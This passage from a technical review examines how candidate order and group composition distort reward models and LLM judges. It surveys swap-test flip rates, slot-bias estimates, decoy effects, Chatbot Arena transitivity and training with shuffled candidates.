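| RM-R1-7B (DeepSeek) | 52.8% | 54.7% | 51.0% | 78.3% | 68.4% | 70.3% |
| Rubric-RM | 70.8% | 67.2% | 67.0% | 80.9% | 78.5% | 80.8% |
| Rubric-ARM | 71.8% | 71.0% | 70.8% | 86.1% | 87.9% | 86.1% |

RRM-7B has by far the largest gap. Its two accuracies on PPE-IFEval differ by 46.2 points and average 52.7%, barely above chance. At least 46.2% of its verdicts must therefore have changed with the order. The share could be as high as 94.6%, because pairs that are right only in order 1 offset pairs that are right only in order 2 when the gap is calculated. Between 5.4% and 29.6% of pairs are right in both orders.

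Some of these changes may be from a correct verdict to no verdict after the swap, rather than from one answer to the other. RRM-7B sometimes reasons at length without reaching a decision, as it did on a question about whether thumb wars are violent.

The result doesn't reveal which slot RRM-7B favours. Xu and colleagues describe the starting order only as the one in the original dataset, which leaves open where the better answers were. But the size of the gap suggests that they were mostly in one slot. If RRM-7B's preference for a slot doesn't depend on the content, a gap of 46.2 points requires the better answer to be in the same slot in at least 73% of pairs. (If 73% are in one slot and 27% in the other, a model that looks only at position has a gap of 46 points.)

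This makes the small gaps of the other models more informative. Both versions of RM-R1-7B are also close to chance on PPE-IFEval, but their gaps are only 4.4 and 1.9 points. A strong and constant preference for one slot would have produced a large gap on the same pairs. Both versions could still have many flips that cancel out.

On InfoBench, RM-R1-7B (Qwen) scores 81.8% in order 1 and 69.9% in order 2, so at least 11.9% of its verdicts changed. RRM-7B has a gap of the same size in the opposite direction. Both models judged the same pairs in the same two orders, so they most likely favour opposite slots on this test set. The direction of the bias can therefore differ between models, and a correction that works for one might make another worse.

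### Reward models for video

Han, Wei and colleagues (2026) measure the flip rate directly in *AesRM*. Their reward models compare two AI-generated videos on qualities such as lighting, sharpness and composition. AesRM-Base outputs only verdicts, while AesRM-CoT first writes an assessment against 15 criteria. For comparison, they test UniRM, a general reward model that compares pairs.

| Model | Flip rate on AesVideo-Bench | Flip rate on GenAI-Bench |
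|---|---|---|
| UniRM | 29.9% | 10.4% |
| AesRM-Base | 16.4% | 10.5% |
| AesRM-CoT | 21.1% | 10.8% |

On AesVideo-Bench, which has about 2,500 expert-labelled pairs, UniRM's verdict flips almost twice as often as AesRM-Base's. On GenAI-Bench, which reflects general human preferences, the three models have nearly the same flip rate. Flip rates therefore depend on the test set as well as the model, so comparing rates from different test sets is of little use in judging which model is more robust.

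Writing an assessment first does not make the verdict more stable here. AesRM-CoT is slightly more accurate than AesRM-Base on AesVideo-Bench (69.4% against 68.9%) but flips more often. Its flip rate of 21.1% contradicts the paper's statement that both AesRM models stay below 20%.

### Estimating the preference for a slot

*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) estimates which slot a model favours and how strongly, which a flip rate doesn't show. It does this for three language models prompted to compare news summaries. Like the image judges, these are not trained reward models.

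Their method relies on the same addition of log-odds as the order shortcut. Let $c$ be the log-odds that the content gives to answer A, and $b$ the bonus for being in the first slot. The model's log-odds for A are then:

- with A first: $c + b$
- with A second: $c - b$

The average of the two log-odds is $c$, and half their difference is $b$. In the earlier example, the stronger answer had log-odds of 1.25 when it came first and −0.44 when it came second, which gives about 0.41 for the content and 0.85 for the slot. With only the 1.25, we could not tell this model from one that has no slot bonus and strongly prefers the answer on content.

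The judges return a choice or a tie, not a probability, so the method pools evidence from many swapped pairs. It reports half the slot bonus, which Zhang and colleagues call $\beta$. A negative value means the judge favours the second slot.

| Judge | $\beta$ | Chance of picking the second of two equal summaries | Picked the second slot in both orders | Picked the first slot in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
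| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.11 | 55% | 68 pairs | 38 pairs |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.57 | 76% | 273 pairs | 27 pairs |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | −2.35 | 99% | 794 pairs | 1 pair |

The probabilities in the table are calculated from $\beta$ and exclude ties. Claude-Haiku-4.5 picked whichever summary came second in about 79% of the 1,000 pairs used in the main experiments. The estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Flash is consistent with no bias.

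All three judges are biased towards the second slot, though by very different amounts. Zhang and colleagues argue that opposing biases cancel out in a panel of judges, but these biases run in the same direction, so a simple vote among the three would keep the bias.

The estimates are better for ranking the judges than for measuring each judge's exact bias. In a test with simulated judges, the method estimated a bias of 0 as 0.01 but a bias of 2.0 as only 1.40, so it may understate strong biases such as Claude-Haiku-4.5's. It also assumes that a judge's slot preference is the same for every pair.

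### Separating order effects from random variation

Many reward models write their reasoning by sampling words at random, so two identical runs can produce different verdicts. Suppose a model picks answer A 60% of the time in either order. The order has no effect on its choice, but two runs disagree 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time, and a swap test would count those disagreements as flips.

The remedy is to repeat the runs without swapping and see how often the verdict changes anyway. Take the model from the earlier example, which picks the stronger answer 78% of the time when it comes first and 39% when it comes second:

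- Two runs in different orders disagree 0.78 × 0.61 + 0.22 × 0.39 = 56% of the time.
- Two runs with the stronger answer first disagree 34% of the time.
- Two runs with the stronger answer second disagree 48% of the time.

Identical runs therefore disagree 41% of the time on average, and changing the order adds another 15 percentage points. If the two probabilities are $p$ and $q$, changing the order adds $(p - q)^2$, which here is $0.39^2 = 0.15$. A large change in the model's probabilities can therefore add only a modest number of flips.

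Han and colleagues' formula counts every flip, whatever its cause, so some of the 10% to 30% could be random variation, depending on how randomly the models produce verdicts. Zhang and colleagues reduce this problem by setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a language model picks its words, to zero.

Random changes affect gaps in accuracy less, because they largely cancel out over thousands of pairs. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward*, when the image judges also received a written rubric, their accuracy on HPDv3 had a standard deviation of only 0.1 to 0.2 points over three runs. Their accuracy still differed between the two orders by 27.8 to 31.6 points, which is far too large to be noise.

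Some of the smaller gaps in the Rubric-ARM test could be noise. When each pair is equally likely to appear in either order, the expected accuracy is the average of the accuracies in the two fixed orders. RRM-7B was close to this average on PPE-IFEval, scoring 51.0% in random order against an average of 52.7%. But on FollowBench, another test of instruction following, it scored 53.8% and 64.7% in the fixed orders and 65.5% in random order, about six points above the fixed-order average. This discrepancy must be due to chance, either in which pairs were swapped or in the model's own randomness. A gap of a few points between two orders is therefore hard to interpret without repeated runs.

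Xu and colleagues summarise each model by the range of its three accuracies, averaged over the six test sets:

| Model | Average range |
|---|---|
| RRM-7B | 22.1 points |
| RM-R1-7B (DeepSeek) | 6.2 points |
| RM-R1-7B (Qwen) | 4.6 points |
| Rubric-RM | 2.5 points |
| Rubric-ARM | 1.3 points |

The range of three noisy accuracy scores is almost always above zero, even for a model that ignores order. Rubric-ARM's judge samples its output at a temperature of 1, so its 1.3-point range could be entirely random. The range could also miss flips in individual verdicts, because flips in opposite directions cancel out in the accuracy scores.

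### Lists of more than two candidates

All of these tests use pairs. Liu and colleagues measured flip rates on longer lists, but in decision models rather than reward models. Results from pairs aren't enough to predict how a reward model behaves with eight candidates, where it could favour the start, the end or somewhere in between.

Longer lists also make the choice of orders more important. Reversing a list of three leaves the middle candidate in place, so a model that always picks the middle slot would have a flip rate of zero on a test that only reverses the list. Rotating the list puts every candidate in every slot, which would reveal the bias.

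The flip rate also depends on which orders are tested. With three candidates, a model that always picks the first slot names a different winner in each of the three rotations, so its flip rate is 100%. Over all six orders, each candidate comes first twice, so the winner is the same in 3 of the 15 pairs of orders and the flip rate is 80%. Researchers therefore need to state which orders they used for their results to be comparable with others.

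### What a swap test cannot explain

A swap test can show that candidate order affects a trained model's judgments, but it can't identify the cause, because different causes could produce the same flip rate. A model could favour the first position because the better answer usually came first in its preference data, because of a bias learned in pretraining, or because its architecture processes the candidates in sequence.

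Comparing different models doesn't settle this either. Xu and colleagues shuffled the candidates when they trained Rubric-ARM and credit the shuffling for the model's stability. But Rubric-ARM also differs from RRM-7B and RM-R1-7B in its training data and its use of rubrics. Rubric-RM, which also uses rubrics, has the second-smallest average range, so the rubrics could account for part of the difference.

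Even when a change to one model lowers its flip rate, the result is ambiguous. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward*, adding a rubric based on examples of human preferences cut Qwen3-VL-8B's gap from 34.6 to 10.3 points without changing the model's weights, while its average accuracy rose from 67.2% to 85.0%. Similarly, Han and colleagues found that AesRM flipped less often if they first trained it to recognise basic visual features such as composition and saturation.

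Both results could mean that the model's preference for a slot became weaker, or that the preference stayed the same and the model became better at judging content. With a slot bonus of 0.85, a pair flips if the content favours one answer by 0.41 in log-odds. If further learning raises the content evidence for the same pair to 1.5, the better answer wins in both orders with the same slot bonus. The model would still flip on pairs of nearly equal quality.

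## Tests that add or replace a candidate

A swap test changes the order of the candidates but keeps the group the same. A test of group-composition invariance keeps two candidates, A and B, in the same slots and replaces a third. Researchers count a reversal if the model ranks A above B when the third candidate is C, but B above A when the third is D.

### Designing the test

Replacing candidate C with D keeps the list the same length. Adding C to a group of A and B makes the list longer, which can change a model's output even if the content of C doesn't matter.

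The third candidate's position also matters. Yang and colleagues' joint reward model computes each score at the candidate's last token, which can only attend to earlier text. Adding a candidate at the end of the list therefore can't change the scores of A and B, so a test that only adds candidates there would find no reversals. Adding the same candidate at the start could change both scores.

As with swap tests, some reversals can be random, so researchers need to repeat runs with the same third candidate.

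The reversal rate also depends on how close the scores of A and B are. If adding C lowers the log-odds of A over B by 0.3, it reverses only the pairs in which A led by less than 0.3. A test set full of clear winners will produce few reversals even if the scores change a lot. When a model returns probabilities, the shift in log-odds is more informative.

### Reversals in model judges

Tripathi and colleagues ran the replacement test on UltraFeedback, a dataset with several answers to each prompt. They used two Llama 3 chat models as judges rather than trained reward models.

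| Judge | Reversals, changed candidate last | Reversals, changed candidate first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 10.5% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.1% | 13.5% |

A and B kept the same slots in both groups, so a constant preference for one slot can't explain the reversals. The rates were slightly lower, from 6.0% to 14.6%, when the judges assessed only how well the answers followed instructions.

Both judges reversed more often when the changed candidate came first. Causal attention may explain this, because the model then processes A and B after the changed candidate. But this layout also moves A and B from the first two slots to the last two, where the judges may be less consistent for other reasons.

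Tripathi and colleagues do not report how often the verdict changes when the third candidate stays the same, so random variation could account for some of the reversals. A judge that preferred the same answer in about 96% of runs would produce a 7.1% reversal rate from noise alone.

The same paper provides indirect evidence of group dependence. When the judges compared answers two at a time, the smaller judge produced cycles in 10.8% of samples and the larger judge in 7.6%. No ranking agrees with all the verdicts in a cycle, so if the judge then ranks the three answers together, it must reverse at least one verdict. Noise and order effects can also cause cycles, although the researchers varied the order to reduce the latter.

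### Removing or adding an option

An early version of the test removed an option instead of replacing one. *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* (Zhao, Wang and Peng, 2024) asked five language models to rank the four options of 1,140 multiple-choice questions. It then removed one option, asked for a new ranking and measured how similar the order of the remaining three was to their original order.

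GPT-4o's rankings were about 80% similar when the missing option was wrong and 66% similar when it was correct. For Llama-3-70B, the figures were about 66% and 50%.

These percentages are hard to interpret. The score is based on the number of edits needed to turn one ranking into the other. If an edit can substitute one option for another, any two orders of the same three options are at most two edits apart, so the score can't fall below 67%. If only insertions and deletions count, a random order scores 67% on average. Llama-3-70B's 50% is below both figures, so something besides a change of preference, such as relabeling the remaining options with new letters, may have lowered it.

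Those models are now old, but newer work finds the same kind of dependence. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives an example from a survey question about the importance of family. With "not at all important" among the options, a model might give 84% to "very important" and 7% to "not very important". Without that option, the figures might be 75% and 15%, even though it had received very little probability. The odds between "very important" and "not very important" would fall from 12:1 to 5:1.

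The best-controlled tests use decision models, not reward models. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) tested a commercial model called Jev. The researchers fixed their analysis before collecting data, ran every order of the options and separated systematic shifts from variation between identical runs. Every option they added moved the log-odds between the correct option and its strongest rival by more than this variation, and the shift grew with the logarithm of the number of options.

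*Rigel-Ladon* (2026) repeats the test on an open decision model. It keeps the correct option and one rival in the list and adds the others one at a time. In the model's Base version, the log-odds of the correct option over the rival rose by 0.24 to 0.54 each time the number of options doubled, which multiplies the odds by 1.3 to 1.7. In the FT version, the log-odds rose by 0.80 to 2.07 per doubling, which multiplies the odds by 2.2 to 7.9.

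For that test, the researchers first converted the probabilities back to raw scores, because the odds in the Base version can change with the length of the list even if the raw scores stay the same. The Base version divides its raw scores by a constant, which is 1.91 for a list of two options and 1.00 for a list of six. A raw gap of 1 between two options therefore becomes 0.52 in a list of two but stays at 1.00 in a list of six.

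A growing lead for the correct option violates IIA but not group-composition invariance, because no preference has reversed. A reward model with this pattern would still pick the same answer, but the gaps between its scores would depend on the size of the group.

### Decoys

A decoy is a candidate that is clearly worse than one of the others and makes that one look better. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one example, the models had to hire a nurse and treat two kinds of experience as equally important:

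| Candidate | Clinical decision-making | Patient care |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 years | 6 years |
| B | 6 years | 3 years |
| C (decoy) | 2 years | 5 years |

A is better than C on both criteria, while B is better than C on one and worse on the other. C should never win, and including it provides no new information about A or B.

Adding C made the models choose A more often. The researchers averaged the choices over every order of the candidates, so a constant preference for one position can't explain the result. The effect appeared in all six occupations for GPT-3.5 and in five of the six for GPT-4. Warning the models about decoys didn't remove the effect. Decoys that were worse than both A and B had little influence.

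This violates regularity, a weaker condition than IIA. Under regularity, adding an option never raises the chance of choosing one that was already there. Regularity holds for any population in which each person has a fixed ranking and picks their favourite from the list, because a new option can take choices away from A but can't add any. The increase in A's share therefore can't come from a mix of people with different but stable tastes.

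### When a near-duplicate joins the group

Not every violation of IIA is an error. Suppose A and B are equally good, so each comes first half the time. Then an exact copy of A, called A′, joins the group.

| | A | A′ | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the copy | 1/2 | – | 1/2 |
| After, under Plackett-Luce | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| After, if people are indifferent between the copies | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

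Under Plackett-Luce, B's share of first places falls from 1/2 to 1/3. But people who preferred B to A have no reason to change their minds, just as dog lovers had no reason to change theirs when "feline" joined the list of pets. The prediction in the last row is more sensible even though it violates IIA, so a model of people's choices that must satisfy IIA gets this case wrong.

A's share of first places halves because the copy takes half of its votes, even though A's quality is unchanged. A reward model that scores quality should therefore give A the same score with or without the copy, while a model that predicts which answer people will pick should split the votes between A and its copy.

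### How assuming IIA can reward the wrong answers

In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu and colleagues argue that human preferences over text cannot satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), because almost any answer has others that say virtually the same thing. Standard reward models assume IIA anyway. When developers turn shares of first places into quality scores, an answer can therefore score low because similar answers took some of its first places.

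Suppose people prefer one style of answer but don't mind which answer in that style they get. A reward model that gives each answer one fixed score will then score two styles equally when each wins in proportion to its share of the candidates. A style that wins less often than that gets a lower score, even if most people prefer it.

This explains the experiment with one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers. GPT-4 wrote 75% of the answers in each group, but the annotators chose one of its answers only about 70% of the time. If they had done so more than 75% of the time, GPT-4's answers would have scored higher than GPT-3.5's. Instead, the reward model's accuracy on new pairs fell from about 70% when trained on groups of two to below 50% when trained on groups of four. The published results cover a single prompt, and GPT-4 simulated the annotators, so the experiment demonstrates the mechanism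 but not how common it is.

Xu and colleagues call the result a perverse incentive because a language model trained on such rewards learns to produce the less popular style. In their simulation, 60% of people preferred the first style, and the starting model already used it 80% of the time. Training on pairs made the language model use that style consistently, but training on larger groups made it use the other one. The starting model contributed to the failure by filling the groups with popular answers, which competed with each other for votes. Direct Preference Optimization, which doesn't use a separate reward model, failed in the same way.

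Another method in the paper failed even with pairs. Inclusive learning trains a language model to produce each kind of answer as often as people prefer it, but it treats every distinct wording as a separate option. Suppose the style that 60% prefer has 10 possible wordings and the other has 100. The model makes each popular wording 1.5 times as likely as each unpopular one, so the popular style gets 15/(15 + 100) = 13% of the output instead of 60%. Xu and colleagues suggest this would favour long answers, since a long answer has far more possible wordings.

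They also suggest breaking a choice from a large group into several pairwise choices, which might be more robust. Whether this helps depends on what the annotators provide. Take one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, where 70% of annotators prefer GPT-4's style:

- **Only the top choice.** A winning GPT-4 answer beats the GPT-3.5 answer once, but a winning GPT-3.5 answer beats three GPT-4 answers. For every 100 annotators, GPT-4 wins 70 of these mixed pairs and GPT-3.5 wins 90. The less popular answer wins 56% of them.
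- **A full ranking.** Annotators who prefer GPT-4's style put all three of its answers above GPT-3.5's, and the others put all three below. GPT-4 wins 210 mixed pairs and GPT-3.5 wins 90, so the popular style wins the correct 70%.

Full rankings therefore avoid the split vote, provided that annotators rank two answers the same way whatever else is in the list.

### What Chatbot Arena votes can show

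Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare anonymous answers from two language models and vote for the better one. It gives each model a single Bradley-Terry score. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, used about 1.8 million of its votes to look for cases where this single score fails.

Each vote compares only two answers, so the data can't show whether a third answer would change the odds. They can show whether the odds multiply, which fixed scores also require. If A beats B with odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C with odds of 3 to 1, A must beat C with odds of 6 to 1.

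This rule failed for related models. Llama 3 70B's results against other models imply that it should beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 60.3% of votes that aren't ties. It actually won 64.7% of 7,797 such votes. Compared with unrelated models, the log-odds between related ones were larger than their scores implied by these factors:

| Relationship | Factor | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Two versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 |
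| Two sizes of one generation | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 |
| Two other models from one lab | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 |

Multiplying the odds by 1.37 raises a predicted 70% win rate to 76%. A smaller set of votes from 2025 showed an effect in the same direction, but the estimates were less precise.

Correlated strengths are one explanation. If two models do well and badly on the same occasions, those swings cancel when people compare the two models directly. The comparison then depends on the few things that differ, so even a small advantage wins consistently. Against an unrelated model, the swings don't cancel, so the result is less predictable.

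The finding doesn't carry over directly to reward models, because Arena scores a language model across many prompts, while a reward model scores one answer to one prompt. Bakshi and colleagues also examined human comparisons of summaries, including pairs in which both summaries came from the same model. The factor for those pairs was 1.17 in the full dataset but 1.02 in the part used to train reward models. They consider this result inconclusive.

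### A menu test with four model judges

To test IIA itself, Bakshi and colleagues controlled which answers appeared together. They had eight language models answer 200 Arena prompts and four other models judge the answers: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-4.1 nano, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The experiment included 138,400 judgments.

Each test compared two groups of three answers:

- **With a relative:** S1 and S2, which come from two versions or sizes of the same model, and an outsider T.
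- **With a placebo:** S1, T and U, where U comes from a third lab.

If the judges satisfy IIA, the odds of T over S1 are the same in both groups. If S2 takes its votes mainly from its relative S1, those odds are higher in the first group. The measure is the difference in log-odds:

$$\delta = \ln\frac{P(T)}{P(S_1)}\bigg|_{\{S_1, S_2, T\}} - \ln\frac{P(T)}{P(S_1)}\bigg|_{\{S_1, U, T\}}$$

Each group appeared in three rotations, so every answer took every slot, but this doesn't fully remove position effects. A judge that sometimes picks a slot regardless of content pulls every answer's share towards one third, and how much this changes the odds between two answers depends on how strong the third answer is. The researchers therefore used one placebo chosen at random and another about as strong as S2.

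The average shift was +0.10 with either placebo. With the matched placebo, the 95% interval was 0.05 to 0.16, and the average was positive for each of the four judges. If T and S1 would otherwise tie, a shift of 0.10 gives T 52.5% of the votes that go to either T or S1. The measured effect is about a seventh of the shift in the exact-copy example, where B's odds over A double (ln 2 = 0.69).

Even this small effect may come partly from combining prompts. Suppose S1 and S2 both have a worth of 3 on maths prompts and 1/3 on writing prompts, while T and U always have a worth of 1. The judge satisfies IIA on every prompt:

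| Group | Maths: S1, T | Writing: S1, T | Average: S1, T |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1, S2, T | 43%, 14% | 20%, 60% | 31%, 37% |
| S1, U, T | 60%, 20% | 14%, 43% | 37%, 31% |

In both groups, S1 beats T by 3 to 1 on maths prompts and loses to T by 3 to 1 on writing prompts. But on average T is ahead in the first group and S1 is ahead in the second, a shift of 0.33. This happens because S2 is strong on the same prompts as S1, so it gets most of its votes on prompts where S1 would otherwise have won.

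When Bakshi and colleagues compared the odds within each prompt, the average shift fell to +0.03, with an interval of −0.03 to +0.09. The shift was +0.12 for both GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek V3.2, and both intervals were above zero. The estimates for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 5.5 were negative, but their intervals included zero.

The within-prompt result is the relevant one for a reward model, because a reward model compares answers to the same prompt. The result is weak evidence that similar answers take votes from each other, and only for some judges. The test used answers from related models, and those answers can differ a lot in wording, so the effect could be larger for near-identical answers.

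Evidence from people is also limited. Bakshi and colleagues analysed PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people rated two to four answers on one screen. Ratings of related models moved together, but choices shifted clearly for only one pair of versions, Claude 2.0 and 2.1.

### Separating spurious from informative influence

A third candidate can also give the model a good reason to change its verdict. Suppose the prompt asks whether 2,047 is a prime number:

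- **A** says that it is prime and gives a confident explanation.
- **B** says that it is not prime, without explaining why.
- **C** says that it is not prime because 23 × 89 = 2,047.
- **D** discusses the history of prime numbers and doesn't answer the question.

A model that can't factor 2,047 might rank A above B when the third candidate is D, but B above A when it is C. This reversal violates group-composition invariance, but C's influence is informative because C exposes the error in A. A reversal rate counts it the same as a reversal caused by the hiring decoy, whose influence is spurious because the decoy gives no reason to think better of A.

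A model that needs the information in C still has a weakness, because it will give the wrong verdict whenever C is missing. If it could factor the number itself, it would prefer B in both groups and so be accurate and invariant.

Researchers can use prompts with checkable answers to separate the two kinds of influence. They could put C and D in the same slot, repeat each run and compare how often the model prefers the correct answer. If the model prefers B to A 60% of the time with D and 80% with C, the added information has probably helped. If replacing D with another irrelevant answer reverses 15% of verdicts but leaves accuracy at 60%, the reversals are spurious or random.

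C also agrees with B, so the model might favor whichever answer has the majority. Replacing C with each of two other candidates would test this. One says that 2,047 is not prime but gives no factors, and the other agrees with A. If the model ranks B higher with the first and A higher with the second, it is probably following the majority and not checking the arithmetic.

An exact copy of A is another useful control. It contains no new information about A or B, so it shouldn't change their quality scores. If a model returns shares of first places, the test has to allow for A and its copy splitting them.

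For prompts with no correct answer, researchers would need to have experts judge A and B carefully, then check whether the model's reversals move towards the experts' verdict. The experts should compare A and B before they see the third candidate, because people are susceptible to decoys too.

Some existing results suggest informative influence but don't establish it. In the ranking test by Zhao and colleagues, removing the correct option changed the order of the others more than removing a wrong one did. The correct option may have helped the models judge the rest, or removing it may have disrupted the ranking for another reason.

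The growing lead of the correct option in *Rigel-Ladon* is similarly ambiguous. Extra options could help the model recognise the right answer, but a model that enlarged every gap in longer lists would also produce this average result if it was usually right. Questions where the model initially prefers the wrong option would distinguish the two explanations, because the wrong option's lead would shrink if the extra options helped the model and grow if they only enlarged every gap.

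*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* also tested asking Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each option. This restored invariance but lowered accuracy. Either comparing the options had made Jev more accurate, or Jev is worse at yes-or-no questions.

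## Experiments that shuffle candidates during training

The Rubric-ARM paper attributes the model's stability to shuffling, but it compares the model with others that also differ in their training data and methods. To measure the effect of shuffling, researchers need to train the same model on the same data and vary only the order of the candidates. Liu and colleagues have run such an experiment on decision models. Other researchers have gone beyond shuffling by directly rewarding models for giving the same verdict in different orders.

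### How to shuffle a ranked group

Suppose annotators rank three answers to a prompt, with answer 1 best, then answer 2, then answer 3. The dataset should record the ranking by answer, not by slot. Shuffling the group then takes five steps:

1. Draw one of the six possible orders at random, each with equal probability. Suppose the draw gives 3, 1, 2.
2. Write the answers into the input in that order. Answer 3 becomes Response A, answer 1 becomes Response B and answer 2 becomes Response C.
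3. Rewrite the label to match. The correct ranking is now B, C, A.
4. Rewrite any references in a written rationale. "Response A cites a source, but Response C does not" becomes "Response B cites a source, but Response A does not".
5. Draw a new order in each epoch, which is one pass through the training data.

Developers who randomly swap the order of candidates within pairs also need to update the labels to match. Otherwise, half the labels become wrong and the data no longer contain any information about quality.

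The fourth step is easy to get wrong. A program has to replace all the letters at once, because changing every A to B and then every B to C would turn the original As and Bs into Cs. The program can also miss phrases such as "the first answer" or "the latter".

A safer method is to write the rationale after shuffling. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) did this for a reward model that critiques two pieces of creative writing and scores each from 0 to 10. Claude 3.5 Sonnet critiqued 1,000 preference pairs, once in each order. It gave the first response the higher score about 60% of the time, so the researchers kept only the pairs for which its scores matched the known preference in both orders. This left 500 pairs, or 1,000 training examples.

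That filter probably removed many of the close comparisons that a reward model most needs to learn, because pairs of nearly equal quality are the most likely to flip.

### Random order, both orders and balanced placement

Random ordering balances the slots only on average. Among 10,000 pairs, the share with the better answer first will typically differ from 50% by about half a percentage point, which hardly matters. But if only 40 of those pairs are about tax law, the typical difference within that group is 8 points. A split of 58 to 42 corresponds to log-odds of 0.32, and a model that can distinguish tax questions could learn to favour one slot by that amount when scoring them. Drawing a new random order in each epoch reduces these imbalances.

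Developers can remove any correlation between an answer's position and whether it is the better one by including every pair in both orders, so that the better answer comes first exactly half the time for every kind of prompt. This doubles the computation per epoch, and the model processes each pair twice, which could make overfitting more likely.

Including every order quickly becomes impractical for larger groups. Rotating a list of four candidates produces four orders instead of 24, but most neighbours stay the same, so a model could still learn from which candidates are adjacent.

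Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, address this by adding the reverse order, DCBA. They found that these five orders worked better than the four rotations alone. Using all 24 orders raised the share of questions with a correct majority answer from 75% to 77% on one test, but took almost five times as much computation.

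### A controlled test on decision models

Liu and colleagues trained every model in their experiment from Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open language model. Each model processes the question and its options as one causal sequence. A final layer compares the model's representation of the whole input with its representation of each option and turns the similarities into probabilities.

The training data contained 891,107 questions from 48 public datasets. The researchers shuffled the options of each question once before training, so the correct option was equally likely to be in any slot. They then trained four versions:

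- a baseline that sees every question once
- a version that sees every question twice, in a new random order each time
- a version that sees every question four times, in a new random order each time
- a control that sees every question four times in the same order.

The baseline was therefore already trained on shuffled candidates, so an overall skew in its training data can't explain its sensitivity to order. The experiment tests the added effect of redrawing the order, but it doesn't show how much the initial shuffle helped, because none of the models trained on skewed data.

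The researchers tested each model on seven datasets. They presented each ten-option question in ten orders, so that every option took every slot once. Average accuracy is the share of correct answers over all orders. Worst-order accuracy counts a question only if the model answers it correctly in every order. A question that the model gets right in nine of ten orders counts as 0.9 toward average accuracy and 0 toward worst-order accuracy.

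| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-order accuracy | Gap | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, one epoch | 67.9% | 57.5% | 10.4 points | 12.7% |
| Two epochs, fresh orders | 68.6% | 58.8% | 9.8 points | 11.6% |
| Four epochs, fresh orders | 67.7% | 58.2% | 9.5 points | 11.0% |
| Four epochs, fixed order | 67.1% | 53.0% | 14.2 points | 16.5% |

Training with fresh orders narrowed the overall average gap by 0.6 and 0.9 points. These improvements are small compared with the variation between training runs. Each figure is the mean of three runs, and on MASSIVE and CLINC150, two datasets with long lists of options, the standard deviation of the gap was between 1.2 and 2.7 points.

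### Why the fixed-order control matters

The four-epoch version with fresh orders both sees new orders and trains for longer than the baseline. The control separates these effects by training for four epochs in a fixed order. Longer training alone widened the gap by 3.8 points, from 10.4 to 14.2. At the same length of training, fresh orders narrowed it by 4.7 points, from 14.2 to 9.5. Because the two effects nearly cancel out, fresh orders would appear to have almost no effect without the control.

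Liu and colleagues suggest that the extra epochs caused overfitting. A model trained repeatedly on a question with the correct option in the third slot can memorise the slot instead of learning why the option is correct. Reshuffling the options each time prevents this, but the model can still memorise the correct option itself, which doesn't help with new questions.

The results by dataset fit this explanation. Four of the seven test datasets also contributed questions to the training data, although not the ones in the test. The other three did not. Averaging the published results for each group gives:

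| Training | Accuracy, familiar datasets | Gap | Accuracy, unfamiliar datasets | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, one epoch | 74.3% | 9.0 points | 59.5% | 12.4 points |
| Two epochs, fresh orders | 76.0% | 8.3 points | 58.7% | 11.8 points |
| Four epochs, fresh orders | 75.6% | 7.6 points | 57.1% | 12.0 points |
| Four epochs, fixed order | 74.8% | 12.2 points | 56.9% | 16.8 points |

More training with fresh candidate orders raised accuracy on familiar datasets and lowered it on unfamiliar ones, as overfitting would do. The gap also narrowed more on the familiar datasets.

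The gap can narrow because a model becomes less accurate overall. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge with up to ten options, four epochs of fresh orders cut the gap from 17.1 to 13.3 points, mainly because average accuracy fell from 38.7% to 35.1%. Worst-order accuracy barely changed, rising from 21.6% to 21.8%. The model's answers became more stable, with the flip rate falling from 32.2% to 27.8%, but they were hardly more often right in every order.

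The result was better on Mind2Web, where the model chooses which element of a web page to use next. Average accuracy rose from 33.6% to 34.5%, and worst-order accuracy from 21.3% to 24.9%.

The gap also depends on how many orders the researchers test. MASSIVE has 60 options per question, so the model has 60 chances to make a mistake. The baseline's gap was larger on MASSIVE than on four-option MMLU (11.0 points against 9.1), even though its flip rate was less than half as high (6.3% against 14.6%). The gap is therefore useful for comparing models on one dataset, but not datasets with different numbers of options.

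These are decision models, and none of the seven datasets involves comparing answers written by language models. The experiment also used only one base model and one training recipe, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to reward models.

The risk of overfitting probably does carry over to reward models, which can overfit in a single epoch. OpenAI found this when it trained one for InstructGPT on pairs from the same rankings. Developers who stop after one epoch never reshuffle a group's candidates, so they would have to include each group in several orders within that epoch to get the same variety.

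### Rewarding correct verdicts in both orders

The loss in shuffled training contains no term for disagreement between orders. Reinforcement learning makes it easy to add one.

Han, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *R3-SQL*, do this for a ranker that compares two database queries written for the same question. The ranker writes out its reasoning and then chooses A or B. During training, it judges each pair in both orders and receives the reward

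$$R = R_{\text{correct}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{both}}$$

$R_{\text{correct}}$ is 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 otherwise. $R_{\text{both}}$ is 1 only if the verdict is correct both before and after the queries swap places. A wrong verdict therefore earns 0, one that is correct only before the swap earns 1, and one that is correct in both orders earns 1.5. The researchers took the idea from J1, a judge model that Whitehouse and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning in 2025.

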